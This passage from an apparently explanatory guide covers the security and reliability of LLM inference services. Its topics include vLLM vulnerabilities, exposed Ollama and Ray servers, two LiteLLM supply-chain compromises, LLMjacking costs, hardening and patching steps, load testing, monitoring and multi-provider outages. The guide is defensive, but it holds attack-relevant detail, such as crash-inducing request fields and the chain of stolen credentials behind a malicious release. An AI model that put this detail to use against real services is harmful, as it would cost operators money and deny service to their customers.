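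| CVE-2026-44222 | 0.6.1 to before 0.20.0 | 0.20.0 | The model accepts images or video | Worker crashes |
| CVE-2026-54234 | Before 0.24.0 | 0.24.0 | The server uses speculative decoding | Engine crashes for all users |
| CVE-2026-116181 | 0.20.1 to 0.28.x | 0.29.0 | The client can set stop tokens | Engine crashes for all users |

According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the image flaw, CVE-2026-22778, exposed a memory address when a client sent an invalid image. The image made the decoding library fail, and vLLM returned the library's error message with the address in it. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers can't predict them. The leak cut the number of possible addresses from 4 billion to about eight, which made it practical for an attacker to run code by exploiting a separate flaw in a decoder.

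Nvidia's Triton server had a comparable weakness in 2025. The security company Wiz found that one of the server's error messages disclosed the name of a private memory area, which an attacker without a login could use as a first step towards running code. Servers, like tools, should keep such details in their own logs and out of error messages.

Another image flaw, published in October 2026, let the uploaded file determine which decoder opened it, regardless of the type declared in the request. On a host with an outdated copy of Ghostscript, a program for processing printable documents, this could let an attacker run commands. The researchers reproduced the problem in vLLM's image loader, but they traced how a web request could reach it only by reading the code. Version 0.32.0 of vLLM fixed the flaw.

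Operators can set `trust_remote_code` to false so that vLLM refuses to run code that comes with a model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes a flaw in which vLLM's own files for two model families fixed the value at true, overriding the operator's choice. To exploit it, an attacker had to get an operator to load a malicious model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) calls the flaw an incomplete fix for two earlier ones. Neither page names a fixed version, but a nearly identical entry, CVE-2026-27893, covers versions 0.10.1 to 0.17.x and lists 0.18.0 as the fix.

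The same setting also failed for the LlavaOnevision2 model family until version 0.28.0. Before version 0.22.0, a malicious model could run code because a different check, according to NVD, had no effect when Python ran in its optimised mode. Given these failures, operators should rely mainly on controlling which models the server can load and treat the setting as a backup.

CVE-2026-54234 affected speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. This check could produce a token number just beyond the end of the vocabulary, which crashed the engine. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54234 Detail*, the requests that triggered the crash were valid, so a filter for malformed requests would have let them through. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* warns that every client loses service until the worker restarts. If a restart takes three minutes, an attacker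 could keep the service down with a few requests every three minutes, and no ordinary rate limit would stop them.

Debian's *CVE-2026-34756* describes a flaw in how vLLM handled `n`, the number of alternative answers a client wants. A single request with an enormous `n` made vLLM create millions of copies of the request before any of them reached the scheduling queue, so a limit in the scheduler would have come too late. The gateway should cap `n`. It should also multiply the token reservation by `n`, because ten answers of up to 1,000 tokens each can use 10,000 tokens.

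The October 2026 advisory on stop tokens describes a similar oversight. vLLM lets a client list token numbers at which the model should stop. It checked that they were whole numbers, but not that they existed in the model's vocabulary, and then used them as positions in a table of scores. A number outside the table could crash the engine or, with a newer component, overwrite neighbouring data on the accelerator. The attacker needed permission to send requests, but a public chat service may require only a free account for that.

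Two other October entries describe values that vLLM's Python interface already rejected but its newer Rust interface let through. An operator who needs only one interface should turn off the other, because a check in one doesn't protect the other.

### Exposed model servers

If a server accepts requests from anyone, attackers can use it without exploiting a software flaw. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but changing one setting can expose it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts over 293 days.

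That number overstates how many hosts are open at any one time. More than a third appeared only once, while a lasting core of 23,000 produced most of the observations. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a post by insecurestack, reports a search in April 2026 that found about 25,000, close to the size of that core. The same post cites a Cisco Talos count of 1,139 from September 2025. If both counts are right, the number of exposed hosts grew 22-fold in seven months, but differences in what the search engine recognised as Ollama may explain much of the gap.

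SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, and treats this as a sign that they can run code or reach other systems. But the label shows only that the model can produce tool requests, so the share of hosts with working tools is probably lower. An intruder can still use any of these servers for computing while the owner pays for the electricity.

Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work over many machines, is a more serious case because its job interface is designed to run submitted code and didn't require a login by default. In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray clusters for months to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. It described another campaign in November 2025. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, disputed that the missing login was a vulnerability, because its documentation told users to keep Ray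 on a controlled network. That describes the design fairly, but the attacks show that some operators hadn't followed the advice.

### Two compromises of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects applications to many model providers. It often holds the API keys for all of those providers, so a malicious version can steal more than a compromised client could. Attackers published malicious versions twice in 2026.

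The first attack, on 24 March, affected LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) traces it to an access token that leaked through Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available on PyPI, the public Python package repository, for about 40 minutes. Customers who ran the official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with its dependencies, were safe because the image was built with pinned versions.

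In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) put the number of affected organisations above 2,500. The article's summary says only that the releases "may have exposed" their credentials, so the figure covers possible exposure, not confirmed theft.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to May, when someone mistakenly published a settings file containing the master key to an internal system for running agents. The company noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The agent using this token only needed to propose code changes, but the token let it change every repository.

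The attacker used that token to collect more credentials, including those of two engineers. LiteLLM normally required an account tied to a device in its office to approve each release, but it had relaxed the rule that week to publish fixes faster. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

LiteLLM version 1.107.0 stayed on PyPI for less than two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads, many of which may have come from automated systems at the same organisations. The malicious code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the code also took the providers' keys from the gateway's database.

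The measures that protected customers in March were not enough in October. LiteLLM had begun signing its Docker images after the March attack, but in October its official build process produced and signed the malicious release. Docker labels such as `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to that release until the afternoon, so customers who used a label instead of an exact hash could receive it automatically.

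Comparing the package with its source would have revealed the change. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), a public record of both attacks, notes that the source code for 1.107.0 didn't contain the three malicious files. The record also includes an assessment from Amazon Inspector, an automated scanner, which found nothing harmful in that version, so a clean scan is not enough reason to install a package.

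Anyone who ran version 1.107.0 should rebuild the machine, because the malware also installed a program that fetched new commands every hour. They should then replace every credential the machine could reach.

### How thieves use stolen model access

LLMjacking is the use of stolen accounts or keys to run models at the victim's expense. The thief may use the models directly or resell access. Martin reports that someone in the October attack tested stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which models they could use. Wang found that the attacker inside LiteLLM's systems looked mainly for keys to model providers. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the release, so its total cost is unknown.

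Microsoft filed a lawsuit in December 2024 accusing a group of using customers' stolen keys to sell access to its AI service.

Estimates of the cost are mostly worst cases. The security company Sysdig, which introduced the term in 2024, calculated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. It based this on the most usage a stolen account's quotas would allow, not on an actual bill. At the prices given earlier, a thief who sent ten ordinary requests a second to GPT-6.2 Astra would cost the victim about $72,000 a day. A low quota would reduce the cost sharply, and a thief who wants to stay unnoticed may use much less.

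The shop's own limits wouldn't stop the thief. Its gateway enforces the $300 daily budget, but someone with the provider's key can bypass the gateway and call the provider directly. Only a quota or spending cap at the provider applies to both direct calls and calls through the gateway.

### Hardening a service in order

Confirmed attacks through open servers or stolen keys are easier to find than confirmed exploitation of the vLLM flaws above. vuln.today reports no known exploitation for most of its entries from autumn 2026, though operators could easily mistake a deliberate crash for an ordinary bug. An operator should therefore close open servers before fixing individual flaws. A company that rents its model, like the appliance shop, can start with step 7.

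1. Require authentication for every endpoint that outsiders can reach. The gateway should enforce it and forward only the paths that the application needs, because some of the server's own endpoints ignore the API key.

2. Separate the internal interfaces from the public one. The inference server should accept connections only from the gateway, and the channels between its workers need their own network. Red Hat recommends restricting access to trusted clients for CVE-2026-54234, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* gives similar advice for another denial-of-service flaw. This doesn't help if the gateway forwards a hostile customer's request unchanged. The gateway should build a new request from a short list of permitted fields, so that settings such as stop-token numbers never reach the server.

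3. Turn off media types that the service doesn't need. A text-only model is the safest choice for a text-only service. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) describes a flaw in which text alone could crash a model that also accepted images, because vLLM interpreted certain words in the prompt as placeholders for missing pictures.

4. Decode the remaining media in a sandbox without keys or network access, and pass only plain pixels or sound samples to the server. If the application has to fetch media from a web address, a proxy should restrict the destination. vLLM's own list of permitted sites needed a second fix in 2026 because two of its libraries read the same address differently. The sandbox should also enforce limits on size and duration. Before version 0.32.0, an ordinary long recording could exhaust accelerator memory on servers running Phi-4-multimodal, although its decoding was harmless.

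5. Load models from an internal store. The safetensors format contains only numbers and their labels, whereas a pickled model file can run code. Someone still has to review any code that comes with the model. The store should keep an exact revision and its hashes, and the server shouldn't be able to download anything else. Pinning the revision in vLLM's settings isn't enough, because versions 0.22.1 to 0.28.0 ignored the pin for some files of two model families.

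6. Install security fixes quickly, starting with a small share of the traffic.

7. Replace long-lived keys with temporary credentials wherever the provider offers them. Permanent keys belong in a store that only the gateway can read, with a separate key for each application, so that the operator can revoke one without stopping the others. If a key appears in a public file, the operator should revoke it even if the file was visible for only a minute. The revocation is complete only when someone has tried the old key and seen the provider reject it.

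8. Set a spending alert for each key. A test server that normally costs $5 a day should trigger an alert at $20, which would be invisible in a company-wide total of thousands. Alerts for a new model or region can catch a thief who is still testing what the account can do. Each key also needs a cap at the provider.

Even after these steps, the gateway remains a valuable target. It should run on its own machine, without developers' login credentials or unrelated cloud keys, so that malware in it can steal only what the gateway needs.

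### Patching without downtime

vLLM flaws published between 26 September and 26 October 2026 had fixes in several versions, including 0.29.0, 0.30.0, 0.31.0 and 0.32.0. A team that updates every quarter would have missed all four for weeks. CVE entries can also appear long after a fix. Several from 25 October give 0.24.0 as the fixed version, and an entry from 6 July had already named that release. Operators should follow the project's releases as well as the catalogue.

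Companies that use a vendor's packaged version of vLLM also have to check the vendor's notices. NVD published CVE-2026-22778 on 2 February, but links to three further Red Hat updates were added to its record as late as 29 June. The vendor may also add a fix without moving to the newer vLLM version, so the version number alone may not show whether the package is fixed.

Updating quickly is also risky, as the LiteLLM attacks showed. A one-week wait before routine updates would have kept out both malicious releases, which were available for only hours. Security fixes shouldn't wait a week, but a reviewer can compare the package with its source before installing it. If the new version isn't ready, the operator can often block the affected field at the gateway or turn off the feature. Many vLLM flaws affect only optional features, such as running prefill and decode on separate machines.

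To update without an outage, the company starts a new copy of the model next to the old one. Once the weights have loaded, it sends test prompts and checks the answers, because the server's own health check can miss a failure. In vLLM versions before 0.31.0, a crafted request could stall all generation while the `/health` endpoint still reported success.

The gateway can then send 5% of new requests to the updated copy and compare its errors, speed and memory use with the old copy's. If they look normal, the gateway moves the rest. The old copy finishes the answers it has started and then shuts down. A long answer in the earlier load calculation would take 320 seconds, so the company should allow several minutes for this and set a deadline. The new copy starts with an empty cache, which makes its first answers slower.

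This procedure needs spare hardware. The company's server can sustain 10.6 requests a second and receives ten, so the company can't stop one copy without starting another. At the assumed price of $25 an hour, a second copy would cost $50 for a two-hour update. A company without access to more accelerators may have to accept a short outage at a quiet hour.

Extra copies of the engine don't protect against a request that crashes it if the gateway automatically retries that request, because the gateway would send it to each copy in turn and crash them all. After a crash, the gateway should retry each interrupted request at most once, on a copy set aside for that purpose, and log any request that was in progress during two crashes.

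### Customers who share an accelerator

Continuous batching puts many customers' requests in the same process and memory pool. The inference server keeps the requests apart through its own bookkeeping, without the barriers an operating system puts between programs, so a bookkeeping error can affect all of those customers.

vuln.today describes two such errors. In versions 0.8.5 to 0.31.0, one customer could crash the engine and end every other customer's request, though only if the server used an add-on that moves cached data between machines. Before 0.31.0, a customer could also supply an identifier that matched someone else's and receive results based on that person's cached image or text. The gateway should remove cache identifiers that customers supply and create its own from the verified account.

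Even a cache that works correctly can leak information about other customers' prompts. An answer starts sooner if the server has already processed the beginning of the prompt, so a customer may be able to test whether someone else recently sent a particular text. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this but uses more memory. In the earlier example, sharing 6,000 tokens of instructions let the pool hold 485 requests. Separate copies for 100 active customers would take up 600,000 tokens and leave room for only 188 requests.

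Running a separate engine for each customer isolates them better, since a crash or a mixed-up identifier affects only one customer. But each additional copy of the model's weights takes another 140 GB of memory. Some accelerators can be divided into partitions with their own memory, which makes separate engines practical for small models. A shop that uses a model to answer product questions can reasonably share an engine and separate the caches. A provider that processes medical records for several hospitals has good reason to use separate engines, and to put them on separate machines if the model runs code or decodes uploaded files.

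## Testing, monitoring and recovering from an attack

Caps, quotas and patches that each work alone can still fail in combination. The safest way to find such faults is to overload a test copy of the service that no customer uses.

### Building the test

The test copy needs the same model, server version, limits and type of accelerator as the real service. Its database should contain made-up customer records, its payment account should not be able to move real money, and its keys should not work on any other system.

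A company that rents its model needs the provider's permission before it runs an overload test. A test that sends ten ordinary requests a second for half an hour would also cost about $370 on GPT-6.2 Sol. The company can run most tests on a small program that returns recorded answers at the recorded speed, then do a short test with the real model.

The test program must send requests on a fixed schedule, whether or not earlier answers have arrived. Suppose it instead simulates 120 users who each wait for an answer before asking again. If answers take 12 seconds, they send ten requests a second. If the server slows and answers take 24 seconds, they send only five, so the load falls just as the overload begins.

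### Four stages of load and failure

Suppose the company from the earlier load calculation has added a second copy of its model. It can now sustain about 21 ordinary requests a second and receives ten.

The first stage tests ordinary load, with the same mix of lengths and bursts as in the company's logs. Running it for half an hour produces 18,000 requests, so the slowest 1% consists of 180 requests. With a run of only 1,000 requests, the result would depend on ten slow answers.

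In the second stage, a small share of requests run to the output limit. Testers can do this without hostile prompts by using vLLM's `ignore_eos` setting, which makes the model continue past its normal stopping point. (The gateway should remove that setting from customers' requests.) According to the earlier formula for the sustainable rate, if 5% of requests run to 16,000 tokens, the two copies can sustain only 5.8 requests a second, and the queue will grow. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, they can sustain 15.6, so the queue should stay short. If it grows anyway, the cap may not be reaching the inference server. Memory takes about three minutes to fill under the 16,000-token limit, so a two-minute test would miss the problem.

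In the third stage, testers make the tools fail. A stand-in for the shop's `track_parcel` can answer after 30 seconds, return an error, or return fifty pages of text. Testers should count how many calls reach it for each customer request, since a high count means several programs are retrying. They should also make the safety filter time out and check that the application still blocks calls to `issue_refund`.

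In the fourth stage, the model provider becomes unavailable. An application can react immediately if the provider refuses connections, but it's harder to handle a provider that accepts requests and never responds. If the application waits 30 seconds for each response, ten requests a second leave 300 waiting, which may use up the gateway's connections. A circuit breaker is code that limits this buildup by stopping calls to a failing service for a while, then letting a few requests through to see whether the service has recovered.

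After each stage, the testers should return to ordinary load and time the recovery.

### Pass and fail criteria

The testers should measure results for simulated honest customers separately from results for the requests that cause the overload. They should also count refusals and completed tasks, using perhaps 200 questions with known answers, because speed alone can mislead. In the image-recognition tests described earlier, the fastest defence refused half of the honest anonymous requests.

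The company might set these example criteria for honest customers:

| Stage | 99% of first tokens within | 99% of full answers within | Requests refused | Test tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 2 seconds | 25 seconds | Under 0.1% | At least 98% |
| 5% of requests run to a 4,000-token cap | 4 seconds | 35 seconds | Under 1% | At least 95% |
| Parcel tool fails | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | Under 1% | At least 95% of those that don't need the tool |
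| Provider lost, after the first minute | 5 seconds | 40 seconds | Under 1% for logged-in users, under 30% for others | At least 90% for logged-in users |

The test should fail, however good the other results are, if spending exceeds a hard cap, a refund is paid twice, a queue is still growing when the stage ends, or response times haven't returned to normal ten minutes after the overload stops.

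The team should also run the second stage once with the 16,000-token limit. This run should fail, and if it passes, the test isn't producing the intended load. The team should repeat the whole plan whenever the model, the server version or the limits change.

### What to log

For every model call, the gateway should record the account, key, model, configuration version, tokens used (including hidden reasoning), why the answer ended, and the tools and documents involved. Gu and colleagues point out that a service under attack can still give correct answers, so monitoring also has to cover signals such as timing, repetition and truncation.

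| Signal | Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | Higher for many users at once | A new model or prompt, or a hostile document that many requests retrieve |
| Tokens per user | A few accounts far above their own history | Costly requests or a runaway agent |
| Answers that hit the cap | A sudden rise in their share | An output-length attack, or a cap that is too low for a new model |
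| KV cache use | Nearly full at a normal request rate | Very long inputs or answers |
| Queue length | Growing while the cache has room | A fault or bottleneck outside the model's memory |
| Tool calls per task | Repeated calls to one tool | A loop, a failing tool or a hostile description |
| Tool descriptions | A change that nobody planned | An unannounced update or a takeover |
| Spending per key | More in the provider's records than in the gateway's | Someone is using the key outside the gateway |

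Alert thresholds have to suit the amount of traffic. Suppose 0.5% of answers normally hit the cap and the alert triggers at 2% over five minutes. The company handles 3,000 requests in that time, so it would expect 15 capped answers, and the 60 needed to trigger the alert would be very unlikely by chance. A small shop with 100 requests in the same period would need only two capped answers to trigger it. That would happen in about one period in eleven without any attack, so the shop should use a longer period.

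### Telling attacks from faults

Floods, costly requests, stolen keys and software faults can all make a service slow or expensive, but they usually leave different traces:

| | Flood | Costly requests | Stolen provider key | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests at the gateway | Far above normal | Close to normal | Normal | Normal, then higher as clients retry |
| Tokens per request | Ordinary, or none if the gateway rejects them | High | Visible only in the provider's records | Ordinary or low |
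| KV cache | Full if the flood reaches the model | Full or filling | No change on the company's own server | Often emptier, because requests fail earlier |
| What the bad traffic has in common | Many new addresses or accounts | A few accounts or one document | One key | One release, region or type of client |
| Quick check | The edge network's traffic counts | The most expensive requests of the last hour | The provider's records against the gateway's | Every change made in the last hour |

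If the provider's records show $95 of use on a key by noon but the gateway logged only $22, the other $73 probably came from requests that bypassed the gateway. A thief may have sent them, or a colleague's test script.

OpenAI has described several faults behind its own outages that an operator could mistake for an attack. On 14 July 2026, a routing change concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on too few servers for about 40 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026). An operator who watched only those servers would have seen what looked like a flood. Operators can tell this kind of fault from an attack by comparing the load on each server with the total at the gateway.

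On 2 June, the coding tool Codex wrongly refused requests with the error code 429, which normally means "too many requests". A system behind the rate limiter was malfunctioning, so the service treated requests as over the limit (OpenAI, 2026). A gateway should use a different internal code when it can't read a user's allowance, so that engineers don't mistake a fault for an attack.

DDoS protection can cause an outage. In September 2025, misconfigured DDoS rules at OpenAI stopped part of ChatGPT's web page from loading, and up to 20% of page loads failed to show answers. Monitoring the model alone might miss such a failure because the model could still be working normally, so operators also need a test browser outside their network that regularly asks a question and checks the reply.

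Checking which routes into a service still work helps operators locate a fault. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration at an outside network company broke OpenAI's websites for about three hours, but OpenAI (2025) reports that the API and the ChatGPT mobile apps kept working. This pattern suggests a fault in the network path to the websites rather than in the models.

### The order of response

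Most of the first steps are the same whatever caused the problem, so the team should start before it is certain of the cause. If a key has been stolen or a tool is leaking data, however, the team should cut off that access first, because a short outage does less harm than continued theft.

One person should lead the response while another saves evidence from the first minute. Restarting the service can erase queues and recent logs, so the second person should copy them before any restart, along with the current tool descriptions, configuration and provider usage records. If a document caused the resource-intensive requests, the team needs the exact version that the model processed.

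1. Protect logged-in and critical users by reserving capacity for them and refusing some anonymous requests early.

2. Lower the caps. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the company's two copies could sustain about 20 requests a second even if 5% of requests ran to the cap. A new cap may not apply to answers already in progress, so the team may also have to cancel the longest ones.

3. Switch off costly features, such as extended reasoning and file uploads, and any plug-in under suspicion. Automatic retries belong on this list too. When demand exceeded capacity for some paid ChatGPT plans on 10 February, OpenAI (2026) refused part of the load and disabled certain retries.

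4. Revoke suspect keys. If the service itself uses one of them, the team should install a replacement first, unless the thief is doing more damage than an outage would.

5. Move traffic to healthy capacity. On 19 July, cloud maintenance reduced one region's capacity and OpenAI (2026) redirected traffic elsewhere, which restored service within an hour of the first errors. Moving traffic helps much less against costly requests, because they move with it. The new capacity must also be compatible. During the February shortage, OpenAI moved some capacity between service tiers with the wrong configuration, which caused further errors.

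### Restoring service without a second outage

Suppose the company's service is down for ten minutes. About 6,000 requests fail, and customers retry half of them in the first minute after it returns. That adds 50 requests a second to the usual ten, nearly three times what the two copies can sustain. If clients spread the same 3,000 retries at random over ten minutes, they add only five a second, and the two copies can handle the total of 15.

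The gateway shouldn't rely on clients to wait. It can admit logged-in customers first, then accept 10%, 25%, 50% and finally 100% of other traffic, holding each level for five minutes. If response times exceed the test criteria, the gateway should go back one level. The team should raise the caps and turn resource-intensive features back on only after traffic is normal.

On 3 February 2026, a faulty configuration broke logins at OpenAI. Most regions recovered within 51 minutes, but repeated login attempts overloaded other systems and slowed the recovery in one region, which took almost three hours (OpenAI, 2026). On 20 April, retries, caching and routing worsened another overload, in the system that authorizes ChatGPT requests. OpenAI recovered by shifting traffic gradually and letting servers keep authorization results for longer (OpenAI, 2026). Some users also had to log in again during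 that outage. An application should show a temporary error when its login system is overloaded, because asking everyone to log in again adds to the load.

Flood protection can also interrupt a recovery. OpenAI (2026) reports that a supplier's network maintenance went wrong on 23 July and cut off traffic to one region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic DDoS protection then dropped traffic in more regions. Full recovery took about three more hours and required an agreement with the supplier to lift the protection and raise network limits. OpenAI doesn't explain what triggered the protection, but returning traffic can resemble a flood. An operator should know in advance whom to call at its edge provider and which limits that person can change.

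The team should also stop automatic deployments until it has removed the cause. Two days later, engineers at OpenAI undid a harmful configuration change, but a bug in the deployment system let it through again. This caused a second outage about an hour and a half after the first ended (OpenAI, 2026).

### The outages of 3 September 2026

A second model provider is a common safeguard against outages, but several providers can fail together. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all to go down at once. The table combines times and causes from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Pulsetic's copies of two provider status notices, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors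 across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26, first notice | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | A failure at SpaceXAI's Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 for the routing error, 16:55 for the status incident | A routing error |

No company has confirmed a common cause, but Claude and Grok may have shared one. Anthropic rents computing capacity in Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's data centres in the Memphis area, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Problems with the two services also appeared within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but didn't name them, and Anthropic didn't say where its infrastructure had failed.

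There is much less reason to link OpenAI's outage to the others. It began more than an hour later and had its own explanation, and small incidents are common enough to overlap by chance. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) counts 230 OpenAI incidents from April to October 2026, with at least one open during 28% of hours. If three providers each had incidents open that often and independently, all three would have one open at the same time for about 16 hours a month. Most of that overlap would be harmless, since the count includes minor problems such as billing errors.

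Those figures also show that an application would switch providers far too often, and sometimes too late, if it did so whenever a status page listed an incident. On 3 September, OpenAI posted its first notice 15 minutes after the routing error began. The application's own failures are a better trigger, for example when more than 20% of at least 50 requests fail within a minute.

### Why a second provider may not help

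Two providers can depend on the same data centre, cloud region or network company, and customers may have no way to find out. These arrangements also change. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, for example, date from May 2026, and either side can end them with 90 days' notice, so a list of dependencies from last year would be out of date.

Choosing another model from the same provider offers even less protection. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026) records that the coding tool Cursor had errors with five of Anthropic's models that day, and that some agents failed partway through their work.

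An independent provider may not have enough spare capacity for new traffic. If two providers of equal size each use 70% of their capacity and one fails, moving all its traffic to the other would raise demand there to 140% of capacity. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down* reports that activity rose at rival services during a ChatGPT outage in June 2026, though it gives no figures. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) says Gemini users also reported problems on 3 September, but this doesn't establish that customers from the other services caused them.

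The shop's own account may be the tighter limit, since a provider may give a rarely used account a small quota. The shop can constantly send 5% of ordinary traffic to the second provider to confirm that the key and the software work. It still has to confirm that the quota covers the other 95%, or pay to reserve capacity.

### Changing models in the middle of a service

A different model may choose different tools, fill in their arguments differently or refuse requests that the first accepted. It may also be easier to mislead with injected text. The shop should therefore run its test tasks and prompt-injection tests on both models before it needs the second. The restrictions inside `look_up_order` and `issue_refund` remain the same, because the shop's code enforces them.

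The safety filter should be checked separately. If it runs on the failed provider, switching only the main model leaves every protected action waiting for a filter that is down. If it runs elsewhere, it may have been tuned to the first model's style, and may block harmless answers from the second model or miss harmful ones.

The shop needs to recheck its token limits for the second model, and prices can differ even more. A task that uses the shop's full token budget costs 12 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol but 48 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. After a switch, the $300 daily budget would cover 625 such tasks instead of 2,500, so the shop could stay online through the outage but use up its budget by the afternoon. It could choose a cheaper second model or set a separate emergency budget in advance.

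Each conversation should stay with one model where possible. If the provider fails halfway through a task, the application should give the second model a record of the completed tool calls so that it doesn't repeat them. When the first provider recovers, the application should send it new conversations gradually and let existing ones finish on the second model. Some connections may still need to be restored after the models are back. After the September outage, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might have to pair the device again.
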